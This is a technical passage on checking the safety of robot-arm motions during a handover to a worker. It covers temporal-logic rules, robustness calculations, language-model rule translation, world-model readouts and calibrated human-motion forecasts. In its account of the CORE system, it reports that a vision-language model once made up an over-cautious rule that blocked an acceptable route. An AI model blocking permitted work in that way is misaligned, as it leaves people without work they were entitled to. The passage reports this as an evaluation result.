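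We can now write three rules for the handover as formulas. Let d be the gap between the worker and the nearest dangerous part of the arm, S the protective separation distance and v the speed of the arm. The arm counts as at rest when v is below 0.01 m/s, because a measured speed is rarely exactly zero.

"Whenever the robot moves, the distance is at least S":

$$G\,(v > 0.01 \;\rightarrow\; d \ge S)$$

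"Do not release the part until the person holds it":

$$\neg\,\text{release}\;\; U\;\; \text{hold}$$

"After a stop signal, be at rest within 0.4 s":

$$G\,(\text{stop} \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,\,0.4]}\; v \le 0.01)$$

These are literal translations, and the release formula has several faults. It requires the worker to hold the part at some point, so a two-second rollout that ends before the worker arrives fails the test even though the arm did nothing wrong. Replacing "until" with "weak until" removes this requirement. The formula also stops restricting the arm once the worker first holds the part, so the arm may drop it if the worker lets go again. Writing G (release → hold) instead requires the worker to be holding the part at the moment of release. Neither version requires the arm to let go, so an arm that grips forever passes both, and a further formula has to require release within, say,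 one second of a steady hold. "Hold" also needs a definition, perhaps that the worker's hand has carried at least 80% of the part's weight for 0.2 seconds.

The stop formula has a similar gap, because an arm that stops after 0.3 seconds and then starts moving again satisfies it. The formula should also require the arm to stay at rest until someone resets it.

### Robustness, worked out by hand

A yes-or-no answer doesn't tell a planner how close a motion came to breaking a rule. Robustness is a number that does. As Tumova and colleagues define it, a condition of the form μ ≥ 0 has robustness μ, and the value of a longer formula follows from the values of its parts:

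$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\varphi \wedge \psi) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)\big), \qquad \rho(\varphi \vee \psi) = \max\big(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)\big)$$

$$\rho(G_I\,\varphi) = \min_{t \in I}\, \rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(F_I\,\varphi) = \max_{t \in I}\, \rho(\varphi, t)$$

"Always" takes the minimum because it is only as safe as its worst moment, and "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment is enough. For "until", the calculation tries every moment at which ψ could take over, takes the lower of ψ's value then and φ's worst value up to then, and keeps the best result. An implication means "not the first, or the second", so the robustness of the separation rule is

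$$\rho = \min_{t}\; \max\big(0.01 - v(t),\; d(t) - S(t)\big)$$

Suppose a rollout starts with a gap of 1.60 m, and the worker and the arm approach each other at their usual speeds, 1.6 m/s for the worker and 1.0 m/s for the arm. A stop signal arrives at time zero. The arm starts to brake 0.1 s later, and S falls as the arm slows.

| Time (s) | Arm speed (m/s) | Gap d (m) | S at that speed (m) | d − S (m) |
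|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.600 | 1.260 | 0.340 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.340 | 1.260 | 0.080 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.093 | 0.988 | 0.105 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.870 | 0.740 | 0.130 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.673 | 0.518 | 0.155 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.180 |

At every step the distance term is larger than the speed term, so the robustness is the smallest number in the last column, 0.08 m, which occurs at 0.1 s. The motion passes, and would still pass if the rollout had placed the worker up to 8 cm too far away at that moment. A world model that predicts a state only every 0.2 s would skip that moment and give a robustness of 0.105 m.

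The same motion fails the stop rule, however. Its lowest speed in the first 0.4 s is 0.25 m/s, so the robustness is 0.01 − 0.25 = −0.24 m/s. If the 0.4 s begin only when the brakes engage, the motion passes. The English sentence is ambiguous, so someone has to decide which reading to use before writing the formula. Tumova and colleagues also mention temporal robustness, which measures tolerance to delay and would be more informative here because the arm comes to rest 0.1 s late.

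Keeping S at 1.26 m throughout would also change the first result. The gap falls below 1.26 m while the arm is braking, and the robustness becomes −0.39 m. At 0.4 s the gap is 0.59 m too small, but the formula gives −0.24 for that moment because the maximum compares metres with metres per second and picks the speed term. When a formula mixes units, the sign of its robustness value is still reliable, but the size depends on how the engineer scales each quantity.

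The separation formula is also stricter than the calculation behind S. If the gap is exactly 1.26 m when the arm starts to react, the arm stops with 0.16 m to spare, as intended. But 0.1 s later the arm is still moving at full speed and the gap is only 1.00 m, so the motion violates the formula. This strictness suits a planner, which should slow the arm before an emergency stop is necessary. A monitor that triggers the stop needs a different formula, which requires the arm to be at rest within 0.5 s whenever the gap falls below S.

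### Rules given in words or images

Few people who work beside robots can write such formulas. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to translate rules from ordinary language. GPT-4 finds the phrases that refer to objects and places, matches them with a fixed vocabulary and translates the remaining pattern. "Don't pick up A before putting B in C" becomes "not holding A, until B is in C". An expert then checks the formula, which earlier research found easier than writing one. Software turns the formulas into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that tracks what has happened so far. If the robot's next action would break a rule, the software blocks it and gives the planning model the reason, so that the model can choose another action.

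The team tried this on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. Some rules set the order in which the robot may enter rooms, and others covered objects and appliances.

| Method | Runs with no violation, room rules | Runs with no violation, object rules |
|---|---|---|
| Planner does not know the rules | 38% | 30% |
| Rules in English in the planner's prompt | 56% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 84% | 94% |
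| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 100% | 100% |

The perfect score is unsurprising, because software that blocks every action that breaks a formula can't fail when the formula is right and a simulator supplies the true state of the world. The runs with unchecked formulas are a better measure of the risk, since mistranslated rules led to violations in 16% and 6% of them. On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules, the Safety Chip again had no violations, while a planner with the rules in its prompt avoided violations in only 34% of runs. That test assumed correct translation and no mechanical failure. In three further tests, the rules made the task impossible, and only the Safety Chip stopped without breaking a rule. The tests used a language model from June 2023, and newer ones would probably be better at translating and following rules. But the Safety Chip checks whole actions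 such as "grab the book", so it would need finer conditions to check how an arm moves while grabbing it.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) leaves the rules in English. A robot constitution is a list of rules included in a model's prompt. In the paper's ASIMOV benchmark, a model reads a description of a situation, often with an image, and judges whether an instruction is undesirable or breaks the constitution. Its answers are compared with human judgements. Some situations come from US hospital records of injuries, and others from photographs of homes and offices to which an image generator added hazards. A language model wrote many of the constitutions by deriving rules from the altered images, merging them, and then repeatedly generating a case that a rule handled badly and amending the rule.

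With the best constitution, the model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time, but this figure is an average over two conditions. In one, the model is prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. In normal operation, the same constitution, which is almost 300,000 characters long, scored 87.7%, compared with 83.6% for the model without a constitution and 88.8% for an amended two-line constitution of 929 characters. The long constitution helped far more in the reversed condition, where it scored 80.9% and the model alone scored 33.6%. That comparison is unfair to the model alone, because it had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, and the prompt had reversed that judgement. All of these results come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model.

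A bigger difficulty for the handover is that ASIMOV checks an instruction before any motion exists. One generated rule is to "move slowly and predictably when working near humans". Software can't test a rollout against this rule until someone defines "slowly" and "near", for example as 0.15 m/s within 1.09 m. A constitution may be useful earlier in the process, for identifying situations that need a rule.

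CORE, the system that Ravichandran and colleagues tested on Spot, turns an image into a region on the floor. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and names relevant objects and one of four relations for each: on, near, around or between. "Around the wet-floor sign" marks an unsafe region and "on the floor" a safe one. Another model finds each object's pixels, and a depth camera places them on a grid of 20 cm squares. The software accepts a square as safe if at least half of its observations were safe. It then computes the signed distance to the edge of the safe region, which is positive inside and negative outside. The smallest signed distance along a path is the robustness of the rule "always stay inside the safe region".

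CORE behaved correctly in 26 of the 30 runs on Spot, 13 of each kind. In one of the four failures, the model made up an over-cautious rule that blocked an acceptable route. The other three came from misidentified objects or misplaced boundaries, so improving the controller would probably have helped little. In 60 simulated runs, CORE succeeded in 95%, compared with 98.3% for a version given the correct rules in advance and 55% for one that had to write its rules before seeing the scene. In some of the simulated failures, the model recognised the hazard too late.

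CORE's language model took 4.1 seconds per image on average, and a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers more than 6 m in that time. At the bench, the method therefore suits cones, signs and types of floor, which stay in place, but checking the distance to a moving person requires a fixed rule and a fast sensor.

### Scoring policies against temporal rules

Engineers can also use formulas to measure how often a policy breaks a rule. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides ten formula templates for kitchen and tabletop tasks, written in a version of linear temporal logic for sequences that end. One requires a stable grasp until release. Another, in nearly the same form as the handover rule, forbids the robot to release an object until the object is fully inside a cabinet or drawer. Others require a released object to settle, or forbid a robot that has touched raw food to touch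 clean things until it has sanitised. Each formula becomes an automaton that reads the simulator's state at every step. An ordinary automaton stays in its failed state after the first violation, so the team added recovery conditions that reset it and let it count repeated violations.

A rule of the form "whenever A, then B" holds automatically if A never happens, so a policy that never picks anything up can't break a rule against dropping things. SafeManip therefore divides the number of violations by the number of times the rule applied. It tested seven policies on 50 tasks in the RoboCasa365 simulator or 40 tasks in LIBERO, with 50 runs per task. One of the seven, Cosmos Policy, is a joint world-action model.

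On LIBERO, policies that succeeded more often broke fewer rules per occasion (a correlation of −0.99). On RoboCasa365 they tended to break more (+0.66), and Huang and colleagues conclude that the most capable policies can be the least safe on complex tasks. The evidence for this is thin, because the RoboCasa365 correlation rests on five policies and isn't statistically significant. The finding that success doesn't guarantee safe execution is better supported. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per occasion as successful ones, but successful runs still had some. In plating and serving tasks, successful runs had a higher rate than runs overall, about 0.10 per occasion compared with 0.06. The rate also rose with task length, from about 0.03 for the simplest RoboCasa365 tasks to 0.075 for the longest.

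None of the templates mentions a person, but they could be extended to do so, and the same automata could run on a world model's rollout instead of a simulator's output. The simulator, however, provides the exact position of every object and exact information about which objects touch. A rollout would have to provide the same information, with whatever errors the world model makes, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even real sensors would make the monitors less reliable.

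### What a trajectory test leaves out

A formula checks only the conditions written into it. The three handover formulas cover a gap, a grip and a speed, so an arm can satisfy all of them while it holds out a part that is too hot to touch. Adding a temperature rule would catch hot parts but not sharp ones. *SafeManip* reduces this problem by attaching rules to properties such as "fragile" instead of individual objects, and its catalogue lists 60 properties for 262 kinds of object and fixture. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, describes a related project called OopsieVerse, which instead judges safety by the damage a simulator registers. This could catch an accident that no rule covers, provided the simulator models that kind of damage.

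Some requirements concern people's states of mind or long-term habits, which the positions and speeds in a rollout don't contain. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention a rehabilitation robot that should support a patient without helping too much. They also point out that as people get used to a machine, they become less cautious and leave it less room. A formula may assume that the worker will wait for the arm to stop, which may be true in the first week and false after three months. If the worker stops waiting, any guarantee that depends on this assumption no longer holds.

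Other duties fall on the manufacturer or the engineer who installs the robot. Standards require a risk assessment, which means listing the hazards, judging how likely and how severe each one is, and deciding what to do about it. They also require considering how people can be expected to use or misuse the machine. ISO 13482 covers hazards under "intended or reasonably foreseeable use", according to Tsai and colleagues' summary. No single trajectory can satisfy or break these duties, because they concern the design process. An assessor looks in documents for evidence that somebody considered, for example, that a worker might lean across the bench to grab a part early.

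An engineer can write the results of a risk assessment as formulas. If the engineer expects workers to reach for the part early, the separation rule can use the speed of a reaching hand, which raises S to 1.46 m at full arm speed. The rollout in the table then fails, because its gap at 0.1 s is 12 cm too short.

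## Reading distance, speed and force from a prediction

The separation rule needs more than one distance. Parma and colleagues represent the person and the robot as two sets of points, each with a position, a velocity and an acceleration. For every pair of points, software computes the distance between them and each point's speed along the line joining them. Software can compute the robot's points without a camera, from the planned joint motion and the known shape of the arm. The person's points must come from the world model, and most world models output pixels or latent vectors rather than positions in metres. There are four main ways to get those positions from the model's output.

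| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Predicted video frames and the camera's calibration | The position of each detected person, in metres |
| Occupancy prediction | Past observations and, in some models, planned actions | The parts of space that will be filled |
| Readout | The latent state | Positions, angles or other quantities chosen in training |
| Vision-language model | Images and a question in words | A label such as "collision imminent" |

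### From pixel error to recovered state

Developers often score a world model by comparing its predicted images with real ones, pixel by pixel. Most of those pixels show the background, so the score is a poor measure of whether the model has placed a person correctly. Mao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models*, proposed scoring the positions of objects. Their "foundation world model" uses Segment Anything, a pretrained image model, to divide each frame into objects, and takes the centre of each object as the state. A language model, GPT-3.5 or Gemma, takes the past positions and actions as text and predicts the next positions. Software can then apply a safety rule directly to the predicted positions, whereas a standard world model needs an extra classifier to evaluate the predicted image.

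In one test, models predicted the motion of a simulated pole balanced on a cart. Ten steps ahead, with the pole upright and a single input frame, the standard model had a slightly lower pixel error than the GPT-3.5 version (0.0031 versus 0.0034) but about four times the average error in the pole's angle (25.5 degrees versus 6.2).

Recovering the state makes a prediction easier to check, but the prediction can still be wrong, and the safety results were mixed. In a simulated moon landing, the standard model classified every dangerous sequence as safe. The GPT-3.5 version, given eight input frames, did so for less than 1% of them, but 50 steps ahead it also rejected most of the safe sequences. On the cart, 30 steps ahead, the Gemma version classified every dangerous sequence as safe, and the GPT-3.5 version did so for at least 77% of them.

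Later work tries to build physical meaning into the model. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, argue for organising the latent state by physical role and training it with several kinds of supervision. Other later papers, such as *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) and *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), focus on how far to trust safety predictions made from images. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) applies scoring by state to robot video, measuring the accuracy of the arm's trajectory as well as image similarity. On one of its three datasets, the method with the best image similarity did not have the most accurate trajectory.

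### Tracking people in video

Tracking starts with a detector that finds each person in a frame and marks points such as the nose and ankles. Software then converts the pixel positions of these points into metres, and the hard part is estimating depth, the distance from the camera. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, compared three ways to make this conversion with a single colour camera, using real video of pedestrians from fixed, elevated cameras.

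| Source of depth | Position error, Zara01 scene | Position error, Hotel scene |
|---|---|---|
| A body point projected onto a calibrated ground plane | 0.59 m | 0.51 m |
| Depth Anything V2, a learned depth estimator, after calibration | 0.81 m | 0.68 m |
| Apparent height from nose to knee | 1.72 m | 1.39 m |

The sideways error was between 0.20 and 0.26 m for all three, so most of the difference between them comes from depth. The height method assumes that the nose is 0.9 m above the knee and estimates depth from how tall that span looks. If a worker 2.0 m from the camera leans forward and the span shrinks to 0.8 m, the basic formula puts the worker at 2.25 m. When the camera is beside the arm, this error is dangerous because the worker is closer to the arm than estimated.

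Failing to detect people was a bigger problem than misjudging their positions. The detector found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in the other, and the software treated anyone it missed as absent. Even with the ground-plane method, a rule to stop when someone was within 0.5 m missed 57% and 78% of the dangerous moments, respectively. The miss rates would probably be lower at a bench, where a worker would be closer to the camera and appear larger.

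A depth camera helps considerably. *FRESHR-GSI* (2025) tested one in simulation and found a mean distance error of 11.3% from the robot's own viewpoint and 5.1% from a second robot's. At the running example's distance of 1.26 m, those errors would be about 14 cm and 6 cm. The errors in relative speed were 16.6% and 9.6%. But a depth camera measures only the present scene, so for future frames either the video model has to predict depth too, or software has to estimate it from the predicted frames.

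Both studies tracked people in current images, and predicted frames add further errors. Mei and colleagues describe objects that vanish and deform, which could also happen to the worker. Camera calibration is easier to fix because the robot's shape is known. *DreamTrue* renders the robot at its recorded joint positions and adjusts the camera parameters until the rendering lines up with the robot in the video. This makes the conversion from pixels to distances more accurate, but it doesn't supply the worker's depth.

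### Predicting occupancy

An occupancy model represents space as a 3D grid, so software can measure the distance from the arm to the nearest filled cell. Wang and colleagues cite OccWorld, which predicts future 3D occupancy for driving. They caution that such models depend on detection, tracking, the treatment of hidden areas and the grid's resolution.

If the grid's cells are 10 cm cubes, measuring to a cell's nearest corner makes the gap up to 17 cm too small when a fingertip is in the far corner. This is safe but may cause needless stops. Measuring to the centre can make the gap up to 9 cm too large when the fingertip is in the near corner. A filled cell doesn't show whether it contains a hand or a cardboard box, so a limit for a particular body part also needs labels. I found no error figure in centimetres for this family of models with people beside a robot arm, though one may exist.

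### Training a readout on the latent state

A readout, or probe, is a small network that turns a latent state into named quantities. Developers freeze the encoder or world model, collect latent states from scenes where the true positions are known, and train the readout to reproduce those positions. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses both linear and nonlinear readouts. If only the nonlinear one works, the latent state contains the quantity in a less accessible form.

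The errors can be small. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPS*, trained a readout on image features from simulated tabletop scenes. From the last 16 frames, it located objects to within 0.9 cm on average in one set of tasks and 1.6 cm in another. When it also received the robot's next actions, it predicted positions three seconds ahead with errors of 1.1 and 1.7 cm. Most objects in these scenes never moved, and for those that did, the three-second errors were 3.4 and 3.2 cm. Assuming these objects stayed still would have given errors of roughly 13 to 32 cm, so the readout had learned a good deal about motion. The readout made these forecasts directly, without a world model's rollout.

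*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) applied readouts to latent states predicted by a world model. In a simulated task with one arm, the error was 2.6 cm for the gripper and 2.2 cm for the object. In a task with two arms, it was 5.6 cm for one gripper. The same readouts had slightly larger errors on latent states from actual observations (3.0, 2.5 and 6.5 cm, respectively). Over the short horizon of one block of actions, the readout therefore seems to limit accuracy at least as much as the prediction does.

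Sometimes the latent state contains almost no information about the quantity being read. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) trained readouts to recover the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis. With models trained only to predict the next latent state, the correlation between the recovered and true angles was at most 0.11. Adding the robot's physical state as a training target raised the correlation to 0.98. Safety checks don't need this readout, because a robot can measure its own gripper angle. But the same problem could also affect quantities that the robot can't measure directly, such as the position of a worker's hand.

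None of these tests measured the distance to a person. To measure it, someone would have to train a readout on scenes with people at known positions and test it on people who were not in the training scenes. Some learned safety filters don't estimate distance in metres and instead use a classifier trained to flag failure from the latent state.

### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models can answer questions about an image without special training, but so far they answer questions about contact poorly. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from simulated homes that a robot and a person share. The model sees images from three moments and decides whether the robot is safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In a second task, it has to warn of a collision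 before contact.

The best model score on either task was 56%, compared with 74% for a human expert, though newer models may do better. The score averages F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, over the three possible answers. Given the same camera views as the models, the expert raised a false alarm in 22% of near misses. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more than three times as often. Depth images did not reliably help. Replacing colour images with depth images reduced GPT-5.5's score for the current state from 51% to 38%, and supplying both left it at 51%.

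The labels also can't be used in the separation formula. The prompt asks for a distance, but the benchmark ranks models only on the labels. Processing time is another obstacle, since CORE took four seconds per image.

### What happens between frames

At 10 frames per second, the example's closing speed of 2.6 m/s takes 0.26 m off the gap from one frame to the next, so a motion can pass the test in two successive frames and break the rule in between. Let d₁ and d₂ be the gaps in those frames, Δt the time between them and V the fastest rate at which the gap can change. Then the smallest gap in between satisfies

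$$d_{\min} \ge \frac{d_1+d_2-V\,\Delta t}{2}$$

Between two frames, the gap shrinks most if the worker and the arm approach each other at full speed and then separate at full speed, returning to the distance measured in the second frame. Two readings of 1.30 m are both above the required 1.26 m, but the worker and the arm could come within 1.17 m of each other between those readings. Adding half the closing distance, 0.13 m, to the required gap covers this case. The margin is cautious because neither a person nor an arm can reverse instantly, and software that also limits acceleration could use a smaller one.

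Predicted frames that are further apart in time need much larger margins. One model in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* predicts frames eight simulation steps apart. At 20 steps per second, that is 0.4 seconds, during which the gap in the example closes by 1.04 m, so the margin would be half that, 0.52 m.

Software usually estimates speed by dividing the change in position by the time between frames, so the same position error causes a larger speed error at a higher frame rate. If each position is off by up to 2 cm, the speed can be off by up to 0.4 m/s at 10 frames per second and 0.8 m/s at 20. Both are well above the 0.15 m/s limit for a trapped hand. Averaging over several frames reduces the error but delays detection of a sudden reach.

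### Why images don't reveal force

Contact force depends on how far two bodies press into each other, and that distance is often too small to see. With the hand stiffness of 75 N/mm from the 2016 specification, a force of 140 N compresses the hand by 1.9 mm and 280 N by 3.7 mm. If a camera spreads 640 pixels across a scene 1 m wide, each pixel covers 1.6 mm. Doubling the force therefore moves the surface by about one more pixel, and the gripper often hides the point of contact.

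*HiTac-WAM* (2026) similarly argues that a failed grasp can look like a successful one, because colour images may show only weak or delayed traces of contact timing, pressure distribution and the start of a slip. Its system therefore predicts touch signals for each action that a pretrained world-action model proposes. *FeelWorld* (2026) predicts whether there is contact, whether the object is slipping, and a latent state that contains force-related information.

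Touch sensing improves predictions. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) adds fingertip sensing to a video-based model. The combined model's error in predicted object motion was 33% lower on average than a vision-only model's. Success on a real robot was up to 35% higher in tasks such as pushing and wiping, but about the same in free-space reaching, where touch adds little.

None of these results is a force error in newtons. *VTAM* (2026) explains that force data are scarce for grippers because the two fingers push in opposite directions, so their forces cancel at a wrist sensor. It trains instead on a substitute for force, computed from how the touch sensor's surface deforms. Fingertip sensors would also miss the arm's elbow hitting someone. For the handover, it is more practical to predict which part of the person's body the arm will touch and at what speed, then apply the speed limits derived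 from the force limits.

### Setting a margin from past errors

The position errors above are averages, but a safety margin has to cover nearly all cases. Conformal calibration sets such a margin from past errors. Suppose an engineer records 99 separate approaches to the bench and takes one predicted gap from each. Subtracting the measured gap from the predicted gap gives the overestimate, which is positive when the worker was closer than predicted. The engineer uses the 95th smallest of the 99 overestimates as the margin. If it is 0.08 m, the required predicted gap rises from 1.26 m to 1.34 m.

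The reasoning is a matter of counting. Put the next overestimate together with the 99 old ones. If the new case resembles the old ones, its overestimate is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest old value is at least 95%. In general, with n past cases and an accepted failure rate α, the margin is the value at rank

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

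where the brackets mean rounding up. The method needs no assumption about how the world model works or how its errors are distributed.

The margin may still be too small in up to one case in 20, and the method doesn't limit how far off the prediction is in those cases. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would require at least 999 past cases. A rollout with ten predicted states also gives ten chances for the margin to be too small, so the engineer can record the largest overestimate in each rollout instead of one gap per approach. Motion between frames needs a separate margin, which at 10 frames per second would bring the total to 1.47 m.

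Missed people have to count as infinite overestimates, because the software treats the space as empty. If five of the 99 cases are misses, the 95th smallest value is infinite and no margin is large enough. Taiwo and Ekechi's detector would fail this way, because it missed more than half of the pedestrians.

The margin is reliable only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. Ninety-nine frames from three approaches don't count as 99 cases, because neighbouring frames share the same errors. New lighting, a knocked camera or a worker who moves unusually fast can all make the margin too small. A planner that searches for motions with large predicted gaps can do the same, because it tends to select motions whose gaps are overestimated. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) addresses part of this problem by grouping past cases according to what the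 robot's camera saw and calibrating each group separately. Its guarantee can carry over to a new place without fresh data, but only if that place looks similar to those in the calibration set.

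## Predicting what the person will do

The arm's future positions follow from its planned motion, so most of the uncertainty in the predicted gap between the arm and the person comes from the person. Engineers can either assume a maximum speed for the person and treat every position the person could reach at that speed as occupied, or train a model on recorded human motion to forecast where the person will probably go.

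### Every position the person could reach

If speed is the only limit, the reachable set is easy to compute. Beckert, Pereira and Althoff, in *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, enclose each part of the upper body in a capsule, which is a line segment with a fixed radius around it. The radius is 0.1 m for the arms and 0.3 m for the torso and head. To cover everything the person could do in a time t, they enlarge the radius:

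$$r(t) = r_0 + v_{\max}\, t$$

At 1.6 m/s, each capsule grows by 0.8 m in 0.5 seconds and by 3.2 m in 2 seconds. If the worker in the handover is 2.0 m from the arm, the set reaches the arm after 1.25 seconds, even if the arm stands still. A two-second rollout in which the arm keeps moving would therefore fail the test whenever a worker is within 3.2 m.

But the robot doesn't have to pass the test for the whole rollout if it repeats the test before every short step and always keeps a verified way to brake. The set then only has to cover the next step and the braking after it, so its size depends mostly on how long the arm takes to stop. In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues used a small arm that stopped within 174 milliseconds, with another 12 milliseconds for sensing and computing. At an assumed human speed of 2.0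 m/s, the person could cover only 0.37 m in that time.

In a test of the method, 28 people assembled a jigsaw puzzle while the arm moved over the pieces. For 15 of them, the robot computed reachable sets around the body and slowed down only as much as necessary. For the other 13, it stopped whenever they came within 0.37 m of a fixed box around its workspace. Over 12 trials on three separate days, the robot's median idle time was 36.2 seconds per trial with reachable sets, 36% less than the 56.6 seconds with the fixed box. The participants' own working times did not differ significantly. After the first trial both groups felt about equally safe, but after the twelfth the group with the fixed box felt safer.

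Planning for the worst case can therefore be practical for a small arm that stops quickly. But this arm moved at no more than 0.43 m/s, and the team located people with motion-capture markers, which few workplaces would use. The comparison was with a fixed stop zone, so it doesn't show how much more time a learned forecast could save.

### A strict rule for normal movement and a weaker one for the rest

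The speed of 1.6 m/s is a convention for placing safeguards, and people can move faster. Using the true physical maximum would close this gap, but the sets become so large that the robot can hardly work. The planner by Beckert and colleagues avoids the choice by checking two criteria before each piece of motion:

- As long as the person moves at up to 1.6 m/s, the arm must come to a standstill before they can touch it.
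- Whatever the person does, every point on the arm must be moving below a chosen speed by the time they can touch it.

For the second criterion, the planner computes three sets, one each from limits on human acceleration, speed and position. Each set contains every position the person could reach, so a motion passes if it avoids at least one set.

The effect on the handover depends on how fast a sudden movement could be. The table uses an illustrative speed of 4 m/s for a lunging hand, a chosen arm speed of 0.25 m/s, and the usual margins of 0.16 m.

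| Requirement | Gap needed at 1.0 m/s | Gap needed at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stop before contact, person at up to 1.6 m/s | 1.26 m | 0.52 m |
| Stop before contact, person at up to 4 m/s | 2.46 m | 1.00 m |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s before contact, person at up to 4 m/s | 2.05 m | None |
| Both criteria (first and third rows) | 2.05 m | 0.52 m |

The combination reduces the required distance only slightly while the arm is moving fast, because the arm still has to slow down before a lunging hand arrives. Once the arm is moving slowly, it can work at about half the distance that a guaranteed stop for every movement would require.

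The team tested this on a six-jointed arm that repeated a pick-and-place routine while a person moved around it. When the arm had to stop before any physically possible contact, the person had to stay 2 to 3 m away to avoid disturbing it. With only the 1.6 m/s assumption, people could come much closer without disturbing it, but when someone moved faster, it wasn't clear that the arm had always stopped in time. With both criteria, the first mostly determined the speed, and the second slowed the arm further when someone was close. The evidence is a laboratory demonstration without a trial count or a comparison of working times.

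The second criterion also limits speed rather than force. The team set the limit at 0.25 m/s in one test and 0.1 m/s in another. In the handover, only the lower limit would protect a hand trapped against the bench.

### Forecasts with a calibrated region

People who walk up to a bench usually slow down before they reach it, and a learned forecast can use this. A typical forecast model takes the recent positions of a person's joints and predicts the next ones. It tends to be least reliable for events that are rare in the training recordings, such as a stumble or a grab for a slipping part. The robot therefore needs a region around the forecast that allows for forecasting errors.

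Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, build such regions from two ordinary camera views. Their software locates the joints in both images, triangulates their 3D positions, and predicts future positions along with a covariance matrix C for each joint. The matrix describes how uncertain the position is in each direction. They then use conformal calibration, as in the earlier margin for predicted gaps, but divide each past error by the predicted uncertainty:

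$$s = \frac{\lVert p - \hat p \rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}}, \qquad \text{radius} = \alpha\,\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}$$

Here p is the true position and p̂ the predicted one. The square root is the standard deviation in the most uncertain direction, and α is set so that a chosen share of the past scores s were at or below it. If α is 5, a clearly visible wrist with a standard deviation of 3 cm gets a sphere with a radius of 15 cm, while a partly hidden one with a standard deviation of 8 cm gets a radius of 40 cm. A fixed margin would have to be large enough for the hidden wrist even when the wrist is clearly visible.

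These spheres replace the worst-case sets in SARA shield, an existing system that lets the arm move only if its path to a complete stop avoids them. On average, the spheres had 7.6 times less volume than sets based on the speeds in ISO 13855, which means about half the radius. If the same radius ratio applied to the worker's movement in the handover, the required gap would fall from 1.26 m to about 0.87 m, though the actual reduction would depend on the prediction time and the camera view.

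The team estimated that dangerous failures occur at a rate of no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 99.999% confidence. This is just inside the range for performance level d, which collaborative applications commonly need, and the team describes it as necessary but not sufficient for that level. The figure applies to a test in which the person spent 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. Someone who worked there all the time would be exposed for 26 times as long. If failures rose in proportion, the bound would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, well outside the range.

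Each joint has its own sphere at each time step, so a forecast with 13 joints and 10 time steps has 130 spheres that could be too small. Thumm and colleagues also describe a stricter version that covers all the spheres at once by calibrating on the largest score in each forecast.

In one cited study, researchers calibrated human-motion forecasts in a learned latent space, aiming for 95% coverage, but coverage was only 79.3% when measured in actual body positions. So even if a world model's prediction region reliably contains the next latent state, it may not contain the worker's hand.

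Because the calibration doesn't cover unfamiliar situations, a monitor checks whether the camera image and the recent motion resemble the training data. If they don't, the software continues with its previous forecast, which gets shorter with every step and so can bridge only a brief interruption. This reduced interruptions in real operation by 24%. However, a stumble may itself make the input look unfamiliar, and the software would then rely on a forecast made before the stumble. The method also assumes that one person is in view throughout and does not yet handle people who enter or leave the workspace. That includes the worker who walks up to the bench, unless the cameras also cover the approach.

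### Allowing contact if it is gentle

Some tasks are impossible if the robot has to stay outside every region the person might occupy. A robot that dresses someone, for example, has to pull a sleeve along the arm, a few centimetres from the skin. *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts a motion as safe if it avoids contact or keeps any contact gentle.

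Their model represents the person's hand and the robot's gripper as two points. It predicts how far the hand moves in one time step from both positions:

$$p_H^{t+1} = p_H^{t} + g\big(p_H^{t},\, p_R^{t}\big)$$

The function g is unknown. The planner estimates it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction and a standard deviation σ, which is larger where there are few similar data. The planner encloses everything within β standard deviations in an ellipsoid, then starts the next step from the whole ellipsoid. The regions therefore grow with each step, but more slowly where the data are good. At each predicted step, the gripper must either stay outside the ellipsoid or move so that the impact stays below a limit for every hand speed the model considers possible. The impact measure is

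$$\Omega = \frac{(1+e)\,\lVert v_R - v_H\rVert}{1/m_R + 1/m_H}$$

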